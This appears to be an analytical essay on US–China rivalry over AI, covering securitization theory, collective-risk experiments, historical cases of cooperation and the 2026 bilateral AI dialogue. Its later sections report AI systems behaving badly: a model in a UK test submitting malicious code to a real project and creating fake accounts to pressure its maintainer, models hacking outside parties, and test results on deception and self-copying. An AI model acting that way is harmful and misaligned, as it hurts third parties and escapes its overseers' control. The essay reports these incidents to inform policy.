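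Most visibly, regulation starts to look like help to China. In 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and that state AI laws could undermine national security. Google asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models, partly on the same grounds. These companies would probably have wanted fewer rules anyway, but the national security framing lets them present that commercial preference as patriotic.

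Even warnings about AI's dangers can end up supporting rapid development. In 2023 Dario Amodei told Congress that AI could pose "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two or three years. He also argued that an American pause would give power to adversaries.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that dropping safeguards to gain a lead is a bad trade even for a government that cares only about winning. By its figures, the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months, so any lead gained this way would soon disappear. Benchmark scores can understate a real lead, though, as suggested by the Commerce Department's estimate that DeepSeek is about eight months behind.

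Framing AI as national security also encourages secrecy. Lene Hansen, in *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2011), points out that once officials have declared an emergency, they can withhold the information people would need to decide that it was over. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay strongly critical of American policy, predicts that the US government and leading companies will keep the most advanced AI capabilities private. Other countries, including American allies, would then find it harder to tell how close anyone was to AGI. They might assume the worst, and an agreement on limits would need more intrusive monitoring to replace the information that companies no longer published.

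The British and American governments also changed the names of their AI safety institutes. In February 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on dangers such as AI-assisted weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or free speech. In June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" to hold back innovators "under the guise of national security".

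The names alone don't show how much each institute's work changed. The British institute still studies loss of control, and in July 2025 it launched a fund of more than £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under human control. The American centre's work changed more. Its duties now include assessing adversaries' AI. That autumn, the centre, which might have exchanged test results with Chinese researchers, instead published an evaluation that found DeepSeek's models less capable and less secure than American ones.

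Proposing limits may also hurt officials politically, although this is harder to document. In November 2025 Leading the Future, a political group funded by AI investors and executives, chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress, had sponsored a state bill on AI safety. The group said such laws would help China win the race. The governor still signed a version of the bill the following month. One campaign doesn't establish a pattern, and outsiders would be largely unable to see any similar pressure on Chinese officials.

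### When a security frame supports restraint

Framing AI as national security also brings leaders' attention, money and legal powers, and some limits may be impossible without them. Biden's order required companies to tell the government about their largest training runs and the results of safety tests. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think ordinary politics could produce this kind of rule, as it does for medicines and aircraft. But Congress had passed no comparable rule, so Biden's depended on the national security frame.

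Measures a state takes to protect itself can also help others. If Washington feared that terrorists would use AI to make a biological weapon, it could require companies to restrict what their models reveal about biology. That would make people in China safer too. Better protection for model weights, even if meant to keep them from China, would have a similar effect because criminals would also find them harder to steal. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think national measures could prepare the way for international ones, as they did with biological weapons.

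Sears emphasises whether leaders want to protect the nation or humanity, while Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells put more weight on what leaders see as the threat and what they do about it. Their view fits AI better, because a purely national policy against AI-assisted terrorism can restrain AI, while an appeal to protect the whole free world from China can speed up its development.

Framing AI as a security issue can do harm even when it leads to restraint. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells mention mass surveillance as an extreme possibility, because a government determined to stop anyone from building dangerous AI might want to watch everyone who could. Under the test in *When Is Securitization Morally Required*, a government has a duty to securitize only after it has tried plausible, less harmful alternatives and they have failed. Neither Washington nor Beijing has tried very hard to regulate the risk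 of losing control of AI by ordinary means, so neither yet has that duty under this test.

### Four ways back to ordinary politics

Desecuritization is the return of an issue from emergency politics to ordinary politics, where people can bargain over it. A leader can't do this just by announcing that AI is no longer a threat, because the announcement still treats AI as a question of security. Hansen identifies four routes to desecuritization in studies of other issues.

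The first is change through stabilisation, in which governments begin to treat an issue in terms other than security while the larger conflict continues. This route comes closest to separating AI risk from the competition. Wæver developed the idea of desecuritization partly from Cold War détente. The sale of H200 chips to China was a step forward, since the Trump administration treated a strategic good partly as a source of revenue. The chip rule of November 2026 was a step back. Exchanging testing methods would be another modest step forward, but the balance of AI capabilities changes so fast that either side could reopen the question of whether to treat the issue as a security matter within months.

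Replacement means that another threat takes the issue's place. A crisis over Taiwan could draw both governments' attention away from AI, but they would then have less reason to cooperate on anything. In a more useful replacement, each government would still see AI as dangerous but worry more about terrorists or uncontrolled AI than about the other's laboratories. A serious accident might cause this shift, or it might equally lead each side to blame the other.

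In rearticulation, an issue stops being a national security matter because the parties resolve the dispute that made it threatening. The model is the end of the Cold War, when the Soviet Union ceased to be an enemy. For AI, this would require something close to a settlement of the US–China rivalry, which is not in prospect. People who say that AI cooperation must wait for better relations are in effect assuming that rearticulation is the only way to take AI out of the national security frame.

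Silencing removes an issue from debate, so the people it endangers are not heard. Hansen's example comes from Sierra Leone, where female former fighters did not get the money and attention that male ones received. Silencing is the easiest route for AI, and probably the worst. A government can stop talking about loss of control while it keeps talking about China. That would desecuritize the shared danger and leave the rivalry as intense as before, whereas separating AI risk from the rivalry requires almost the reverse.

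### Does the theory explain the difficulty?

Securitization theory risks being circular. If the only evidence that an audience has accepted something as a threat is that exceptional measures follow, then its acceptance cannot explain those measures. Researchers need separate evidence of what the audience believes, which word counts of official texts and studies of speeches do not provide.

Concern about relative gains offers a simpler explanation for many of the same facts. Governments that expect to lose power from a limit will both oppose it and describe it as dangerous. If so, the expected loss of power causes both the opposition and the rhetoric. Sears's cases cannot easily rule this out, since the great powers refused to share control of the atomic bomb, which they valued highly, but agreed to ban biological weapons, which the United States valued much less and the Soviet Union secretly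 kept making. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, call existing explanations for such failures disparate and ad hoc, and look for a better one in how people think about humanity's future running out.

Framing seems to have some effect of its own. The American institute changed its name and duties within five months of Trump's return to office, although neither AI nor China had changed nearly as much. Trump's dislike of regulation may explain part of that, but talk of a race made the change easier to defend. Despite the same talk, the Senate rejected the ban on state AI laws, and Trump allowed sales of advanced chips to China. The theory therefore helps explain why some limits are hard to propose in Washington or Beijing. To predict whether a government will accept a particular limit, it is probably better to start with what it thinks it would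 lose.

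## Do shared dangers make rival states cooperate?

The shared-danger argument rests on the general claim that rivals cooperate when something threatens them both, and the best-known evidence for that claim comes from a summer camp.

### The Robbers Cave experiment

In 1954 the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his team ran a three-week camp at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. It took in 22 boys, according to Simply Psychology's *Robbers Cave Experiment*. They were eleven or twelve years old, came from similar Protestant families, and had never met. The experiment had three stages, as Sherif, Harvey and colleagues (1954), in *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation*, describe:

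1. The boys lived in two separate groups, the Rattlers and the Eagles, and each group developed its own leaders and rules.
2. The groups met in a tournament with prizes that only one of them could win. They were soon insulting each other and raiding each other's cabins.
3. The staff tried to end the hostility.

Shared meals and films did not help, because the boys used them to trade more insults. The staff then set what Sherif called superordinate goals, which both groups badly wanted and neither could reach alone. The boys had to deal with a water shortage, pool their resources to get a film, and start the only vehicle that could fetch their food.

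Relations improved a good deal. Sherif reports in *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict* that the share of friendship choices that went to boys on the other side rose from almost none to 23 percent in one group, and rose to 36 percent in the other. The most hostile ratings, such as that all the others were "stinkers", fell from 21 to 1.5 percent of the total in one group and from 36.5 to 6 percent in the other. But this took a series of tasks, and the boys went back to quarrelling as soon as they had solved each of the first few.

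At a camp in 1949, Sherif had also united hostile groups against a common enemy. He did not use this method in 1954 because uniting some groups against others leads to larger conflicts.

Later research has damaged the experiment's reputation. In *The view from the boys*, the psychologist Perry (2014) drew on interviews with former campers and staff. The staff were supposed to keep their distance, but they supplied matches for burning flags and adjusted scores to increase the rivalry. They chose athletic boys, whom they expected to compete harder, and let the Eagles win the tournament for fear that homesick boys would leave. A similar camp had failed in 1953, when a winning team congratulated the losers on their sportsmanship and some staff pulled down a tent, hoping one group would blame the other. Perry later wrote a book about the experiments. According to a review in *Australian Book Review*,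 it argues that Robbers Cave was a biased attempt to confirm Sherif's hypothesis.

Most of this criticism is about how the fighting started, but it also affects the result. If adults had to work so hard to produce the conflict, it was probably shallow and easy to end.

Perry also repeats the psychologist Michael Billig's point that the camp contained three groups, because the adults were one too. The adults fed both sides, kept the violence within limits and arranged problems that neither side could solve alone. No authority does this for the United States and China, which is the main reason the camp is weak evidence about states. The Rattlers also gave up nothing they might need in a later fight when they helped start a truck, and everyone could see who was helping.

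### Paying to avoid a loss

Games played for money more closely resemble the choices governments face. In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues published a "collective-risk" game, designed with climate change in mind. Six students received €40 each, and in each of ten rounds, each could put €0, €2 or €4 into a joint account. If the account reached €120, they all kept whatever they had left; otherwise, they risked losing all of it.

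Ten groups played at each probability of loss. Five groups reached the target when the probability was 90 percent, one when it was 50 percent, and none when it was 10 percent.

A player who paid a fair share of €20 in a successful group went home with €20. A player who paid nothing in a failing group kept an average of €36 when the probability of loss was 10 percent, €20 when it was 50 percent and €4 when it was 90 percent. Failure was therefore sensible at 10 percent, and at 50 percent the two outcomes were worth the same on average. At 90 percent, success was worth five times as much as paying nothing and failing, yet half the groups still missed the target.

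The experimenters told the students the probability, but governments have to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe themselves. If one government puts it at 90 percent and another at 10 percent, they in effect face different payoffs from cooperating.

Governments also act on behalf of other people, which seems to make cooperation harder. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (2016), Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues divided groups of 18 into six "countries" of three, each with one representative who decided how much to pay toward a shared target. In the first game, 33 percent of these groups reached the target, compared with 60 percent of groups in which six people played for themselves. The experimenters had picked the first representatives at random, so the most likely explanation is that people bargain harder when their own side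 is watching. Voters then tended to re-elect representatives who had paid less.

In 54 percent of all the games, other players fully made up for what selfish players had failed to pay. Groups also succeeded more often with practice, from 40 percent in the first game to 67 percent in the third. Neither finding applies well to AI, because one country's caution cannot make up for the other's recklessness, and governments may not get a second attempt after a catastrophe.

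### When nobody knows where the threshold is

Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to pay, but some groups in an experiment published in 2014 by the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg did not. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes how ten players each had €11 to spend on poker chips and a separate €20. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to every player. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, each player lost €15 of the €20.

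In one version the threshold was 150 chips. In four others it was equally likely to be any number within a range. Ten groups played each version after exchanging proposals and non-binding pledges.

| Where the threshold lay | Value to the buyer of one more €1 chip | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Exactly 150** | about €15 if it completes the total | 8 of 10 |
| **145–155** | about €1.55 | 4 of 10 |
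| **140–160** | about €0.80 | 0 of 10 |
| **135–165** | about €0.55 | 0 of 10 |
| **100–200** | about €0.20 | 0 of 10 |

The middle column follows from the rules and explains most of the result. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip within that range cut the chance of disaster by about one percentage point. This was worth 15 cents to the buyer, plus the 5 cents that the chip paid out, so a selfish player would not spend €1 on it. But all ten players gained 20 cents each, or €2 in total, so the group was better off if somebody bought it. A selfish player would buy the expensive chips only when the range was narrower than about 16, which is roughly where cooperation reappeared.

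The uncertainty that matters is where the disaster begins. In an earlier experiment, published in 2012, Barrett and Dannenberg found that uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

Nobody knows what level of AI capability would lead to a loss of control, or whether there is a sharp threshold, and experts don't agree on a plausible range. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) counts the spread of AI among these dilemmas. It cites research showing that an uncertain threshold does the most damage when people also don't know how likely each possible value is. A country that gives up one large training run would therefore accept a definite loss for a small and disputed reduction in risk, and its rival would share the benefit.

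Cooperation on AI is less hopeless than the table suggests, for two reasons. With two main countries instead of ten players, each gets a larger share of the benefit of its own restraint. Governments can also agree on a limit, such as a maximum size for training runs, without knowing where the real danger begins. The 2°C climate target is a limit of this kind. But scientists did not identify 2°C as the point where warming becomes dangerous, and a year after agreeing on the target in Copenhagen, governments were already discussing 1.5°C. An agreed limit is easier to change than a real threshold, and a country that exceeds it may suffer nothing unless others punish it.

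Early warnings could help if they are precise. Hurlstone and colleagues ran a version of Milinski's game in which the threshold was either $120 or an unknown amount between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some groups with the unknown threshold learned that the range was narrower. The share of groups that paid at least $120 was:

- 90 percent when they knew the threshold
- 30 percent when it stayed unknown
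- 40 percent after a warning that it lay between $84 and $156
- 70 percent after a warning that it lay between $108 and $132

With only ten groups in each version, the difference between 30 and 70 percent could be due to chance. The AI equivalent of the narrow warning would be a test that showed fairly precisely how close a model was to escaping control, and no such test exists.

Research could narrow the range, but someone has to fund it. In a mathematical model, Fernández Domingos and colleagues found that information about the threshold is worth buying only if it costs much less than cooperating. When buyers share what they learn with their group, cooperation emerges at a lower level of risk. This supports exchanging test results between American and Chinese researchers, as Sheehan and others propose. In the same model, false information can bring cooperation close to collapse, which is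 a reason to be careful about sources.

### Alliances against an enemy

States have often joined with former opponents against a more dangerous state. Walt argues in *The origins of alliances* that they do this to balance against threats, not simply against power. A state looks more threatening if it is powerful, close and well armed for attack, and if its intentions seem hostile. Nazi Germany fit this description in 1941, and the United States and Britain were allied with the Soviet Union for the next four years, although they had distrusted its government since 1917. By 1947 the United States was organising resistance to the Soviet Union.

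This fits Walt's broader observation in *Why alliances endure or collapse* (1997) that alliances often collapse when their members come to see the threat differently. But the pattern is less regular than many scholars assume. In *Victims of Success?*, the political scientist Davis examined victorious great-power coalitions from 1814 to 1945 and found that only the Second World War coalition broke up roughly as balance-of-power theory predicts, and that the victors quarrelled mostly about politics and ideology. Neither account is encouraging for the United States and China, which also disagree about ideology.

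The American and British alliance with the Soviet Union had limits even during the Second World War. The Americans and British shared trucks, aircraft and food, but they built the atomic bomb without telling the Soviet Union, which found out through spies. They kept back the technology most likely to matter after the war, and AI may well be a technology of that kind.

Rival states have less reason to unite against a danger such as a virus or an accident than against a common enemy. A virus has no army or intentions, so by Walt's criteria each rival would still see the other as the greater threat. An enemy also ends uncertainty by attacking. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, Soviet leaders did not need to estimate where the threshold for disaster lay.

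If an AI escaped control and acted against both governments, it might count as an enemy in Walt's sense. But an alliance formed then could be too late.

### COVID-19

COVID-19 killed millions of people, including more than a million Americans, and did great damage in both the United States and China. Some American politicians hoped the pandemic would change priorities. *Will a Divided World Survive Common Threats?* cites Senator Bernie Sanders, who argued for easing tensions with China so that the two countries could work together on pandemics and climate change.

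Relations between the United States and China got worse during the COVID-19 pandemic. In March 2020 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army might have brought the virus to Wuhan, while Trump called it "the Chinese virus". In July the United States gave notice that it would leave the World Health Organization, which Trump accused China of controlling. Some scientists did cooperate. On January 11, 2020, a team led by Zhang Yongzhen in Shanghai published the virus's genome, and foreign vaccine developers were soon using it. The authorities closed Zhang's laboratory on January 12.

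The United States and China had cooperated better in 2014, when both sent medical staff and soldiers to fight Ebola in West Africa. That epidemic was far away, and neither could blame the other for it.

COVID-19 reached the two countries at different times. In February 2020 it was mainly China's problem, and American officials described the risk to Americans as low. By April China had largely suppressed the virus, while about 2,000 Americans were dying every day. Each government could also do much on its own to protect its people, by closing borders, ordering lockdowns and developing vaccines. Other countries most needed China to share information about the outbreak's origins, which they had no independent way to get.

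One view is that better relations would not have solved this last problem. Majalla's *The Center Cannot Hold*, the source of the passage on Sanders, argues that easing tensions would not bring cooperation on health, partly because Beijing cannot credibly commit to being more open. In a column for The Japan Times (2020), the historian Hal Brands went further and argued that only a favourable balance of power produces cooperation on terms Americans would like. The pandemic gives this little support, since the United States was the stronger country throughout and still could not get the records it wanted from Wuhan.

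### When a shared danger has helped

Taken together, the experiments and the historical cases suggest that a shared danger is more likely to produce cooperation when:

- Both sides think it likely. Milinski's groups succeeded mainly when the chance of loss was 90 percent. In an experiment recounted in *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms*, cooperation rose at once when the risk increased. It declined only slowly after the risk fell, because people had come to expect it of each other.
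- It is near. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 brought the superpowers close to nuclear war, and within a year they had set up an emergency line between Washington and Moscow. People differ in how they respond to nearness, though. In *Cooperation in the face of disaster*, Swedish participants gave more from the start when a loss was looming, but participants in the Philippines, who had more experience of real disasters, did not.
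- It threatens both about equally. If one side expects to suffer less, it can wait, or demand a price for helping.
- Neither can deal with it alone. In the late 1950s the American virologist Albert Sabin had a new polio vaccine but few suitable children to test it on at home, where most had already received an older one. The Soviet Union needed a vaccine and gave Sabin's to millions of its children.
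- Each can check what the other does. Satellites, for example, let the superpowers count each other's missile launchers before they agreed to limits in 1972.

These conditions come from a few well-known cases, and some cases of cooperation did not meet all of them. The Soviet Union lost about 27 million people in the Second World War and the United States about 400,000, and Stalin long suspected his allies of delaying an invasion of France so that the Soviets would do most of the fighting. The alliance still held because Germany was so dangerous to all of them. China and the United States cooperated against Ebola, though the outbreak was far from both, because helping required little of them. The conditions probably matter most when cooperation demands a lot and the danger is still in doubt, as with AI.

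### A danger that the rivals produce

AI adds a difficulty that none of these conditions covers. Smallpox and Nazi Germany threatened the rivals from outside, whereas an AI catastrophe would come from the United States and China themselves as they pursued something they both want.

A change to Milinski's game shows how much a lead over rivals could matter. In the original game, the money players held back gave them no power over each other. Suppose everyone else pays a fair share and one player's refusal would make the group fail. Refusing is then the better choice if the chance of loss is below 50 percent. If the money held back also bought a lead over the other players worth another €40, refusing would be better at any chance below 75 percent. If the lead were worth €360, the limit would be 95 percent.

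Warnings may also make rivals compete harder, because evidence that AI is becoming dangerous is often evidence that it is becoming powerful. Chinese companies, for example, responded to Anthropic's Mythos model by seeking their own versions. By contrast, a rising death toll only makes a virus look worse, and the water shortage in Sherif's camp did not make the tournament prizes more valuable.

In one respect, though, the danger from AI is easier to deal with because the two countries produce it themselves. Even perfect cooperation in 2020 would have left both with a virus to fight. The United States and China could reduce the danger from AI simply by doing less, and as long as they build the most capable systems, they would need few others to agree. A warning would be most likely to persuade them if it made AI look dangerous without making it look useful. For example, a model that wrecked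 its own developer's systems would probably encourage cooperation more than one that broke into somebody else's.

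## Do Washington and Beijing treat AI risk as a common threat?

Neither government is likely to hold back on AI unless it believes the danger is real. Officials in both capitals now talk about AI risk often, but they would have reasons to do so even if they did not much fear it. What the two governments have tested, agreed to and given up is therefore better evidence of their beliefs than what their officials have said.

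The danger is already real. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. But when researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked no less often. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had also seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks by humans since September, though it thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received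 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Many of the 830 probably involved AI.

### Recognition in Beijing

The clearest official Chinese warnings about loss of control come from regulators. In September 2025 a national standards committee published the non-binding *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* under the guidance of China's internet regulator. It covers familiar problems such as biased data, as well as models that spread knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that escapes human control. Preventing loss of control is one of its principles. It also warns that open-source release can pass a model's flaws on to everyone who builds on it, which is notable because most of China's leading models are open.

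The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has also looked for these dangers. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested 18 Chinese and foreign models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception, and models copying themselves. In each area, the laboratory set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line that no model should cross.

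No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and some reasoning models crossed it for deception or self-copying. In biology and chemistry, the researchers could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line. These results are more than a year old and a poor guide to current models, but they suggest that a laboratory close to the Chinese state looks for much the same dangers as American and British testers do.

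Xi's own statements are brief. At the White House on September 24, 2026, he spoke of a responsibility to "ensure that development of AI is always under human control". He repeated this in Shenzhen on November 19 and called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

Roytburg (2026) points out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Xi's September remark closely matched what speakers had told the UN Security Council a day earlier. But the phrase "human control" had already appeared in Chinese ethical guidelines for AI in 2021 and in China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. Five years of repetition suggest a settled position rather than a line written for the White House. However, Chinese officials adopted the phrase when no AI was capable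 of escaping anyone's control, so it may express less alarm than it seems to. "Human control" could also include the party's control over what AI tells people.

### Recognition in Washington

American statements vary more. On September 14, 2026, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Ten days later, before meeting Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is" and that the Justice Department was America's guardrail. On October 4 he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). By early November he didn't mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026).

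These positions conflict less than they seem to. Trump used the word "hoax" for the claim that AI would destroy humanity, and a task force under the intelligence chief is better suited to dealing with hackers and hostile states than with a model that escapes its developers' control. The president seems to have accepted that people can do serious harm with AI, but there is much less sign that he worries about loss of control.

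Bessent, who leads the talks with China, gave a fuller account in a November 10 speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. In prepared remarks quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that none of this commits either country to slowing down.

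Bessent apparently believes in a shared danger from AI but ranks it below losing the race to China. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) quotes him telling an audience in September that if China pulled away, "then nothing else would matter".

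### Did scientists prepare the ground?

Experts from the two countries discussed AI's dangers long before Trump and Xi did. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University began a dialogue on AI and national security in 2019. Since October 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together Western and Chinese scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

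Participants in the International Dialogues proposed red lines for AI at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024. The red lines would bar AI from copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking undue power, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceiving its makers. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked for red lines that governments could verify.

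The clearest sign that this work may have had influence is that the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested for most of the same dangers a year after the Beijing meeting. But American AI companies had published similar lists by then, and the laboratory could have borrowed from them. Some Chinese participants also have access to the government. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, for example, has chaired its expert committee on AI governance. However, Chinese officials did not get the phrase about human control from the scientists, because it appeared in the 2021 guidelines, two years before the scientists first met.

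There is even less evidence of influence in Washington, where the talks with China grew out of trade negotiations and meetings between the presidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the UN Security Council on September 23 for shared reporting of AI incidents, but Bessent had proposed a similar idea to Chinese officials three days earlier. The unofficial dialogues may have helped Chinese institutions decide what to test for, but they probably had little to do with when the two governments started talking.

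### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The Biden administration held one official meeting with China on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides did not hold a second round.

Trump and Xi revived the idea of a dialogue on AI between their governments when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry confirmed that they had agreed to hold one, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that Anthropic's Mythos had made the subject urgent for the US Treasury, which was working with the country's eleven largest banks to fix weaknesses in their software. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that he wanted a protocol "to make sure non-state actors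 don't get a hold of these models" (quoted in Awesome Capital's blog post *Bessent*, 2026).

Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists hostile American moves around the time of the visit, including a White House memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. Specialists disagreed about what the visit had achieved. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising", while DigiChina's *Forum*, at Stanford, found the promise of the new channels uncertain.

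Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan on September 20 for the first session under Trump. He proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). The two sides did not discuss chip export controls, and Beijing did not immediately respond to the proposal (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). The state news agency's account in China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), treats the exchange as part of economic and trade consultations.

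China answered within a week. After the Washington summit, the two governments published nearly identical statements setting up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and promising a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind, and said both countries had agreed to use the term. The Chinese State Council's statement, however, announced an "AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

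The summit brought no major breakthroughs, though the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reports that China called the AI dialogue an "important pathway". In October, officials were discussing whether AI cooperation could be one outcome of the next summit, according to sources cited in The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026).

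That summit took place in Shenzhen on November 19, on the sidelines of a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to the Chinese account, the two sides will draw up an action plan for their relationship and, as reported in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), cooperate more on AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they also agreed on "minimum guardrails", and that Trump said the two had discussed superintelligence without defining it. Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions no such agreement, and nobody has published a list of the guardrails. Trump told foreign leaders the same day that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). "Minimum guardrails" is therefore probably a phrase from the conversation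 and not yet a set of rules.

### The November session and the unfinished channel

It is unclear whether the session promised for November took place. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described it as due. Xinhua's account of the summit has one sentence on AI and does not mention a separate session. The officials may have missed the date, met without announcing it, or counted the presidents' conversation as the session. The two governments do not appear to have announced any result from it by early December.

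The incident channel also lacks most of what it needs to work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that neither government has explained which incidents would justify using it or what a notification would contain. EconoTimes adds that public statements do not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

Incidents from 2026 show why these details matter. That summer, OpenAI's models hacked outside parties including Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. A narrow rule would not have required Washington to tell Beijing, because the target was not Chinese, but a broad rule would have, because a model that breaks into one company's systems could break into another's. The British test of Mythos 5 is a harder case because an American model attacked a stranger's software while a British agency was in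 charge, and Britain is not part of the channel.

A government that sends an alert also reveals to a rival what a laboratory's models can do and admits that the laboratory failed to control them. Each government might therefore prefer a high threshold for its own alerts and a low one for the other's. Companies will usually know about an incident first, so governments will usually have to wait for their reports before using the channel.

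A telephone line also works only if someone answers, and a government can refuse simply to show its anger. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) therefore recommends that Washington and Beijing make a habit of talking before they need it. At the Security Council, Amodei suggested starting with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then developing ways to verify commitments, and only then building a global alert system. The United States and China have started with alerts, which require less of them.

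### Is it only talk?

Most of what the two governments have said about AI risk is what economists call "cheap talk", statements a speaker can make without giving anything up, and it serves their other interests. Roytburg observes that talk of human control lets Beijing appear as the responsible party. China is also courting developing countries through the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which it launched in July with 29 countries. Bessent also sought influence abroad when he spoke in May of putting "U.S. values" into AI practices and rolling them out to the world.

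A government's agreement to an incident channel is weak evidence that it sees AI risk as a common threat, because a government that only wants to look responsible also has good reasons to agree. Suppose, using invented figures, that a government that sees a common threat would accept the channel 95 percent of the time, and one that only wants to look responsible would accept it 85 percent of the time. An observer who starts out thinking the two equally likely should, after seeing the agreement, put the chance of real concern at about 53 percent. Accepting a burdensome limit on its largest training runs would be stronger evidence. If a concerned government would do so 30 percent of the time and an unconcerned one 2 percent of the time, the same observer should put the chance of real concern at about 94 percent.

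The talks also face mutual suspicion about slowing down. Trump has resisted calls for slower development, arguing that it would help China catch up. The Shandong-based columnist Chen Xia, quoted by Asia Times (2026), predicted before the Washington summit that it would produce "a handful of toothless risk management clauses". Chen thinks the United States wants global AI rules that would keep other countries permanently behind. At the Security Council, Pakistan, a founding member of China's new organisation, warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

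The two sides even disagree about why they are talking. Bessent told CNBC in May that the talks were possible "because we are in the lead". Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times think Washington asked for them because it fears that China is winning. Both explanations are about who is ahead in the race, and either could be true even if AI were not dangerous.

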